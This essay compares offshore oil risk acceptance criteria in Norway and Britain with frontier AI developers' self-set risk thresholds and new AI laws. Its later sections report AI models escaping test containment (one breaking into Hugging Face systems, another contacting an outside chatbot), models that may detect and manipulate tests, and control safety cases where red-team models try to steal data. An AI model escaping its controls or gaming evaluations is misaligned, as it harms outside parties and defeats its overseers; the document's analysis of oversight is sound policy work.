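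The limit stayed the same for more than 20 years while the risk fell almost tenfold. In 2020, people spent about 55.5 million hours on Norwegian production installations. At that level of activity, a FAR of 10 would mean 5 or 6 deaths a year, or more than 100 in two decades. (Vinnem equates the limit with about one death every two years, but these hours give roughly ten times that.) These installations had only two fatal accidents from 2001 to 2020. Vinnem's estimates of actual risk also include an allowance for major accidents.

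Vinnem concluded that the companies' limit had little or no influence on conventional platforms. The strictest criteria for new platforms had for many years been the regulator's own requirements for the loads that the main safety functions must withstand. These requirements still include the 1 in 10,000 figure. The same companies were working under both kinds of limit, and the regulator's had more effect on what they built. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the two limits covered different things, and a limit on what the structure must withstand is easier to design for than a limit on average deaths.

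Norway has a problem with occupancy similar to Britain's. Companies have installed a few unmanned wellhead platforms with very little safety equipment, and Vinnem expects many more. The companies appear to reason that crews can tolerate a higher risk on board because they visit so rarely, and to overlook crews that move from one such platform to the next.

### Whether the limits improved decisions

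Aven and Vinnem, two of Norway's best-known risk researchers, had questioned the whole approach much earlier, in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria* (2005). They worried that companies would concentrate on meeting the limit and give too little attention to finding the best overall solution. People in the industry, they wrote, generally thought that a risk analysis was meaningless without a limit to compare it with. Limits also played a more active part in Norwegian assessments than in British ones, where ALARP carried more weight.

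Suppose a company has two possible layouts for a platform with 100 people on board. One has a FAR of 6, and the other has a FAR of 3 but costs £2 million more. Both are below the limit of 10, so a company that checks only the limit will choose the cheaper one. But the safer layout would avert about 0.53 expected deaths over 20 years, at a cost of £3.8 million per death averted. A company willing to spend £6 million per death averted, a figure typical of British offshore work, would choose the safer layout.

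Companies could also set limits that they already expected to meet. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, notes that a Norwegian standard requires companies to set their criteria before they carry out an analysis, which should stop them from choosing a limit to fit the result. But a company that has already commissioned analyses of a dozen platforms knows roughly what the next one will show, and can set a limit that the platform will almost certainly meet. The analysis then serves to confirm that it does. *Integrating analyses of the risk of occupational accidents into the design process* (Kjellén and Sklet, 1995) had already described the Norwegian rules as requiring companies to use risk analysis to *prove* that they met their criteria.

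Vinnem (2014) wrote in *Offshore Risk Assessment* that the methods used in offshore risk studies were rarely challenged because offshore accidents hardly ever endanger the public. He thought this might help explain why North Sea analysts sometimes showed little interest in improving their models.

By 2020 the regulator had similar doubts. It commissioned a review and observed in the brief that many analyses set out to compare risks with criteria even when the results were clearly far below them. The review, *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* (Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues, 2020), found that the criteria were mostly trivial to meet and that quantitative limits generally did not encourage companies to go beyond the minimum.

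Aven and Vinnem proposed replacing the limits with ALARP, according to Vinnem's later summary of their work from 2006 and 2007. They expected this to reduce risk more for the same cost, because a company would spend less time confirming that it met a limit and more time comparing possible improvements.

Vinnem no longer supports this proposal, which assumed a few large operators willing to pay extra for safety. Most of today's operators arrived after Norway introduced a tax refund for exploration in 2005. Vinnem describes them as small and medium-sized companies more focused on costs, and thinks the industry has gradually moved from continuous improvement to "good enough". Some operators had also used reverse ALARP to argue against accepted good practice. Vinnem expects that without any limits, companies would be harder to supervise and decisions easier to manipulate.

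This argument is more credible because Vinnem was giving up a position he had helped to create, though as a risk consultant he also had a professional interest in keeping numerical analysis important. Abrahamsen and colleagues partly support him, finding that ALARP did not work well in practice because it reduces risk only if somebody has a reason to propose improvements. The British evidence is more encouraging, but British companies have to document the measures they rejected as well as those they adopted, and Norwegian rules require much less of this.

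### Why a company prefers a loose limit

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argued in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* that the authorities, rather than the industry, should set any risk limits. Their argument uses expected utility theory, in which a decision maker assigns a value to each possible outcome, weights that value by the outcome's probability and chooses the option with the highest total.

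Applied to a platform, the theory can be set out like this. A company with wealth $w$ can keep the yearly probability of a major accident at $p$ by spending $c(p)$ a year. A lower $p$ costs more. If an accident would cost the company $L$, its expected utility is:

$$EU(p) = (1-p)\,u\big(w-c(p)\big) + p\,u\big(w-c(p)-L\big)$$

The function $u$ describes how much the company values each level of wealth. If it values every pound equally, maximising expected utility means minimising $c(p) + pL$, the cost of prevention plus the expected loss.

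The company counts only its own losses, such as the platform, lost production and any compensation it has to pay. Workers' families, fishing communities, taxpayers and other oil companies may bear further losses, which economists call negative externalities. If these come to $E$, society should minimise $c(p) + p(L+E)$. The cost of prevention is the same but an accident is worse, so the best $p$ for society is lower than the best $p$ for the company.

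In an invented example, an accident costs the company £1 billion and everyone else £3 billion. Keeping the annual probability of an accident at 1 in 1,000 costs £1 million a year, and each halving of the probability doubles that cost. The annual cost of keeping the probability at $p$ is therefore $c(p) = k/p$, with $k$ equal to £1,000, and the probability that minimizes this cost plus the expected loss is $\sqrt{k/\text{loss}}$.

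| Yearly cost | Company's best choice, 1 in 1,000 | Society's best choice, 1 in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | £1 million | £2 million |
| Expected loss to the company | £1 million | £0.5 million |
| Expected loss to others | £3 million | £1.5 million |
| **Total** | **£5 million** | **£4 million** |

Moving to society's choice would cost the company £0.5 million a year and save everyone else £1.5 million, so a company that acts only in its own interest won't do it voluntarily.

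The company also has a reason to set its official limit even higher than the risk it prefers. A limit of 1 in 500 would not constrain it now, because it already intends to stay at 1 in 1,000, and the looser limit would leave room for a future platform that is unusually expensive to protect. Abrahamsen and colleagues made this point in their 2020 review, writing that weak criteria are the right choice from a company's perspective because ambitious ones restrict it unnecessarily. Vinnem likewise assumed that companies had left their limits unchanged to preserve flexibility.

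The argument fits what happened in Norway quite well. It predicts loose limits that companies rarely tighten, and it explains how platforms could become much safer while the limit stayed at 10. It also implies that a loose limit isn't evidence that a platform is dangerous, because the limit isn't what keeps the platform safe.

### Knowledge, liability and effort

One reply is that companies know their own platforms better than a regulator does. If a second platform in the example cost four times as much to protect, society's best choice there would be a limit of 1 in 1,000, at a total cost of £8 million a year. A regulator that imposed 1 in 2,000 on both platforms would raise the second platform's total to £10 million. This is a good argument against setting one strict limit for every installation. It doesn't show that companies should make the final decision, because knowing what protection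 costs gives a company no reason to count other people's losses.

Vinnem suggested that an operator propose its own limits, with reasons, in the development plan for a new field, and that the regulator refuse to approve the plan if the limits were too weak. Alternatively, the regulator could set the limits itself or tie them to accident statistics, so that they would not stay the same for decades while the risk fell.

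Lawsuits and lost reputation can narrow the gap considerably by making companies bear more of the damage. If the company in the example had to pay £2 billion of the £3 billion that others lose, its best choice would be about 1 in 1,700, close to the 1 in 2,000 that would be best for society. But a company can't lose more than it has. One worth only £250 million would choose 1 in 500, however large the damages the court awarded. The arrival of smaller operators in Norway may therefore have widened the gap.

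Reputation is also a limited incentive. Vinnem thought a serious spill off northern Norway could lead politicians to restrict or even close down the whole industry. Operators as a group would have good reason to set stricter limits there, but they had not done so. If one company caused such a spill, its competitors would bear most of that loss.

The reply that worries me most is that companies may treat a regulator's number as the point where they can stop.

 

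Whewell saw this happen with QRA in Britain. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that a limit can make a platform less safe overall if meeting it uses money that would have paid for better improvements elsewhere. However, Norwegian companies also treated meeting their own limits as good enough, so this is a problem with limits in general, not only with those a regulator sets.

Regulators may not choose strict limits either. Abrahamsen and colleagues pointed out that a regulator also has to balance safety against other interests and will avoid an ambitious limit if it can't foresee the consequences, so they expected it to set a fairly weak one. The economic argument shows that society would benefit from a stricter limit than a company would choose, but it doesn't guarantee that a regulator will find that limit or be willing to impose it. The 1 in 10,000 design criterion shows that a regulator can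 sometimes set a strict limit.

### An unsettled question

Abrahamsen and colleagues described three options for Norway without recommending one: dropping the legal requirement for criteria, requiring only a few specific ones, or improving the present system. Vinnem added a fourth, which he preferred, in which the regulator would decide how strict the companies' limits must be. He noted that Norway's civil protection directorate had already set such limits for other hazardous activities. He ranked dropping the criteria last and advised against it altogether.

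The regulator then commissioned a follow-up project, which Aven helped carry out. Petroleumstilsynet's *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023) sets out to compare the advantages and disadvantages of all four options as a basis for possible changes to the rules. Petroleumstilsynet is now the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, and the 2026 edition of its guidelines includes section 9, so operators must still set their own criteria.

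## AI developers' own risk thresholds compared, 2023 to 2026

Much like Norwegian operators, the companies that develop the most capable AI models write their own risk thresholds without needing a regulator's approval. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, from October 2023, describes the basic approach. A company specifies risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if the safeguards aren't in place.

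METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. The eight included the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although Anthropic rewrote its conditions in 2026.

### Thresholds that measure capability

HSE's limits applied to the risk remaining after a company had added its safeguards, whereas AI developers' thresholds mostly describe what a model could do without safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model has "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only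 a general goal.

A model that reaches a threshold may still be safe enough to use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to deploy a model at the lower "High" level only once the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". At the "Critical" level, safeguards must also meet that standard during development.

The nearest equivalent to HSE's 1 in 1,000 is the phrase "sufficiently minimized", which has no number attached. Suppose a model without safeguards would enable one disastrous cyberattack every 10 years, and safeguards prevent 99% of them, leaving one every 1,000 years. Two companies could both follow the rule and still disagree about whether that risk is "sufficiently minimized" or intolerable.

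Anthropic and Google DeepMind also rely on judgement at this point. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and a summary of the DeepMind framework by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies.

| Company | Current framework | Main thresholds | Standard for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
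| Anthropic | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, one for automated research | A risk report explaining whether the benefits justify the risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025, under revision | High and Critical capability | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
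| Google DeepMind | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Critical capability levels | A documented safety case | An internal governance body |

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists a summary of "Risk Acceptance Criteria" in its contents, a term Norwegian law also uses. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, calls the latest version's governance section thin and says the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

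### Changes to the thresholds and responses

The next table lists changes to companies' thresholds and to what they promised to do if they reached one. Most of the dates come from Anthropic's changelog and Google DeepMind's list of versions.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | First policy, with a commitment to pause if safeguards are not ready for the next level of capability |
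| December 2023 | OpenAI | First framework: development may continue only if the risk after safeguards is rated High or lower |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind | First framework, built around critical capability levels |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Reaching the threshold for autonomous replication now prompts more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. New threshold for AI research |
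| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind | Recommended security levels for each critical capability |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | New threshold for help to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. AI research threshold split in two |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" risks, but OpenAI may adjust its standards if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections |
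| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Its third-level security standard no longer has to stop any sophisticated insiders |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind | New level for harmful manipulation, and explicit decisions about whether risks are acceptable |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Complete rewrite, ending the unconditional commitment to pause |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold redefined. Anthropic notes that it may still pause in other circumstances |
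| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind | New "tracked" capability levels and a stricter security standard |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold redefined again |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | Announces that it will revise its framework |

AI developers have changed both their risk limits and what they promise to do when a model reaches one, whereas in the North Sea the published limit stayed the same while companies changed their calculations. The AI developers' changes are easier to see because the developers publish their frameworks, while most safety cases are confidential. Some of the changes have made the frameworks stricter.

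Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has changed most often. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI capabilities were improving twice as fast as before and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. It measures progress by "effective scaleup", which combines extra computing power with more efficient methods. If the normal rate is ninefold a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold a year, because two years of normal progress (9 × 9) would happen in one.

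The July 2026 revision clarified that automation does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that progress without AI's help would have fallen from ninefold a year to threefold, and automation brings it back to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, and that this situation could continue without one. The reasoning is sensible, but it means a company could depend heavily on automated research without triggering the strongest recommendations.

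The May 2025 change is closer to what happened offshore. Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before first applying it to a released model. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people misusing a model, and that they were more likely to do this by getting round its safeguards than by stealing it. That may be right, but a company that changes a standard shortly before having to meet it faces the same suspicion as an operator that recalculates its risk when the first result is above the limit.

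### From a promise to pause to a promise that depends on rivals

The largest change concerned what Anthropic would do if it couldn't make a model safe enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic announced the replacement in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

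Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it could not commit to following alone.

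Anthropic kept some conditional commitments for models that cross the AI research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until its overall risk reduction is at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, the situation that worries Anthropic most.

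OpenAI had already moved in this direction. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reported that the company might adjust its standards if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, though OpenAI said it would do so cautiously.

Abrahamsen and Aven's economic argument about offshore companies explains part of this behaviour. A developer that pauses bears most of the cost, while the public receives most of the benefit. The public also benefits less if a rival soon builds the same model. Offshore, by contrast, shutting down an unsafe platform did not make a neighbouring platform more dangerous.

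### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold for the first time, when it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in an unreleased model called Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stronger security requirements. This was a cautious reading of the threshold, similar to Oil & Gas UK's advice that a calculated risk should be below the limit by more than the uncertainty.

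OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. According to Fortune (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this threshold, and the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had more evidence by 1 September and designated Astra as Critical.

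So the threshold seems to have affected what the company did, although a serious incident that another OpenAI model had just caused may also have influenced it. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, the model bypassed the controls separating it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI published a report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research each investigated it independently.

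The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's threshold for requiring safeguards during development. Its framework required them only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report by 日本時事新聞, says that the main model involved was a research model about the same scale as Sol. Similar scale does not prove similar capability, but an undeployed model that OpenAI never intended to release had caused harm outside the company.

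Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework now that models were approaching the framework's thresholds. Changing limits just as they begin to apply looks suspicious, but OpenAI said it needed a broader approach, and it had already extended its safeguards to more of the training process. OpenAI has not published the new framework, so it is unknown whether the thresholds will be stricter.

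### Safety cases and release reviews at OpenAI

On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

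OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out how the company handles a model from training to release. 日本時事新聞 describes three stages:

1. **Research.** OpenAI trains and tests the model in isolated environments and relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
2. **Internal deployment.** Employees use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, company messages and source code. OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on systems that detect dangerous requests or actions.
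3. **External deployment.** Customers use the model. OpenAI adds further testing before release and investigates misuse afterwards.

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold release. The internal safety group may examine these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. This resembles HSE's procedure for assessing a safety case, except that OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether to accept it.

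An incident in September shows why someone should also check whether safeguards work as described. In August OpenAI wrote that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. On 20 September a model in training found a gap in the network controls and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work did not stop for 2.5 hours. It isn't clear that this alert had the highest priority, so OpenAI may not have broken its rule. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

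### Who may reject a developer's criteria

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress and pointed to its own framework. The commitments are voluntary, so nobody has the power to reject a company's thresholds.

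California's SB 53, which TensorFeed dates to September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer fails to publish a framework, breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about its risks. The law gives the attorney general no power to reject a threshold as too lenient, so a developer that publishes a lenient threshold and follows it has complied.

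The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. It asks developers who sign it to write acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers normally define tiers based on what models can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. As under the British Regulations, they choose the criteria themselves and must justify them. They must also allow a safety margin and use the criteria to decide whether to proceed.

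Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can evaluate a model, require further safeguards if it has serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and signing the code is one way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission could therefore object that a company's criteria do not meet this duty, but it has no official maximum risk to compare them with.

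Companies have responded to these laws by writing separate compliance frameworks. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic published one in December 2025 and OpenAI did so in May 2026, and both kept their voluntary policies. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models regulated by both SB 53 and the AI Act, and that the company reviews it at least once a year. A company could weaken a promise in its voluntary policy without changing its compliance framework, so anyone assessing such a change would need to compare both.

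GovAI says that company frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the AI Act. These laws adopt the companies' method but don't set a risk limit. In the British offshore industry, by contrast, companies mostly repeated limits that HSE had published.

### The offshore comparison

In the table, the precedent "holds" if the two situations are similar enough for offshore experience to be a direct guide, and "fails" if the offshore regime relied on something that AI developers lack.

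| Feature | Offshore | AI developers | Does the precedent hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission before operating | HSE must accept the safety case | The company approves its own models | Fails |
| A regulator's starting figure | Refuge failure below 1 in 1,000 a year | None | Fails |
| A legal duty beneath the criteria | Reduce risk to ALARP | Mitigate systemic risk in the EU, follow one's own framework in California | Unclear |
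| A shared measure of risk | Individual risk and TRIF | Each company's own capability levels | Fails |
| Failure data | Decades of leaks, injuries and deaths | A few published incidents, plus test results | Unclear |
| Staff able to check the analysis | A specialist division of HSE | New regulators, and assessors chosen with the company's involvement | Unclear |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly offshore workers | Mostly the public | Fails |

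Offshore companies knew that HSE could refuse a safety case, so they promised large improvements to win acceptance. AI developers don't need to bargain like this. The closest thing to a permission system was a US government request in June 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer because of security concerns. This shows that a government can influence a release without a licensing law, but a company can't know in advance what evidence such a request will demand, and the next government may not make one.

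SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It specifies how severe an incident must be, but not how often one may happen. HSE's 2001 limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people specified both. Without a frequency limit, two developers can agree on what counts as a catastrophe but accept chances of causing one that differ by a factor of 100.

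ALARP required offshore companies to keep reducing risk after they had met their own limits. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks might come to require the same, but by December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. SB 53 has no such requirement, so a company that meets its own threshold under that law can stop reducing risk.

Duty holders calculated temporary refuge impairment frequency (TRIF) in different ways, but inspectors knew what it was supposed to measure. "Critical" at OpenAI and a "critical capability level" at Google DeepMind do not refer to the same quantity, so a model could cross one company's threshold and not the other's.

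Companies would need a common rule on whose risk to count, as well as a common measure. Anthropic allows itself to justify going ahead partly by marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other developers' models already pose. If five developers each add a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe, each can describe its own contribution as small, while the public faces a yearly chance of about 5 in 1,000. The occupancy adjustment on normally unattended platforms had a similar effect for crews that visited several of them. Anthropic guards against understating risk in this way by also promising to assess the total risk left by its own models and to acknowledge when that is high. Its board and the trust that helps to govern it must approve any decision that relies heavily on marginal risk.

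**Failure data.** Offshore accident records could not confirm a refuge failure frequency of 1 in 1,000, but they did help analysts estimate leaks and ignition. AI developers have few incidents to learn from, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessors couldn't. They do have one advantage, which is that they can test a safeguard thousands of times. If $n$ independent attempts to break it all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is roughly:

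$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 failed escape attempts, the chance that any one attempt succeeds is probably below 1 in 1,000. But a training run with a million similar opportunities could still include up to 1,000 escapes. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in training. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests, a problem that doesn't arise when testing an offshore platform's fire walls.

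Even HSE's specialists tested only selected parts of each safety case. In AI, much of the outside expertise belongs to private organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work on OpenAI's premises under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Anthropic must get its trust's approval for outside reviewers, who should not depend on the company for their survival. It guarantees a full review only if a highly capable model's risk report leaves out important information, but the trust can request one at other times. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work. These assessors could become as good as HSE's specialists at finding mistakes, but they can't stop a company from going ahead.

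HSE's upper limit for workers is the wrong precedent for AI, because AI could harm the public, for whom HSE set a stricter limit. Even the public limit, 1 in 10,000 a year, would be far too weak for a disaster that affects a whole country. Suppose AI causes an accident every ten years that kills one person in 1,000. Each person's yearly risk is 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. In a country of 60 million, each accident would kill 60,000 people. Any numerical standard for AI would have to limit the frequency of large disasters directly, and offshore companies' own criteria varied most on that limit.

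The public also has less opportunity to object than offshore workers did. Those workers had safety representatives who could question a refuge they might have to shelter in, but most people a dangerous AI model would harm have no connection with the developer.

### Arguments about borrowing safety cases and numerical limits

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It calls the debate about using safety cases for frontier AI "nascent" and seeks to rethink the foundations. The definition best fits release, but the Hugging Face incident happened during testing. That supports OpenAI's proposal to require a safety case before training continues, although a developer then has less evidence about how the finished model will behave.

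OpenAI objects that each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity, so a safety case for AI may never be as rigorous as one for a nuclear plant. One reply is to base the safety case on the safeguards instead of predicting everything a model might do, as Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) tried in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. Their example is an AI agent that works inside a company and must not leak sensitive data. A red team plays the attacker by building models that try to steal data in a realistic copy of the workplace, and the developer measures how often the safeguards stop them.

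The safety case then depends on three claims: the red team's models are about as good at stealing data as the real one could be, the safeguards work at least as well in actual use as in the tests, and the developer extrapolates cautiously from the results. Reviewers can challenge each of these claims. Uncertainty remains, since a more capable model could find a method that the red team missed, but OpenAI could have tested the network gap of September 2026 in this way.

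Another dispute is whether companies should state a maximum probability of disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that such limits are more principled than capability thresholds because they specify how much risk is too much. Their main drawback is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. The paper therefore recommends using risk limits to help choose capability thresholds, but basing decisions mainly on the latter. It suggests that regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

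This compromise avoids a pass mark that depends on a fragile calculation, which was Whewell's complaint about offshore QRA. Someone must still estimate how much risk a given capability creates, and a threshold expressed in words could hide an optimistic assumption in that estimate. Publishing the estimate with the threshold would at least let outsiders see it.

Anthropic found that listing required controls in advance was too rigid, and it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. Cullen preferred goal-setting rules for similar reasons. But Anthropic concedes that one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI likewise called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability.

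OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing thresholds that all leading developers would share. Developers would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place before crossing each one (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Sharing the thresholds answers the objection that pausing alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage. OpenAI suggested tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and using the first check to assess how well people can monitor a model. It did not specify where the first threshold should be or what evidence would be enough to pass.
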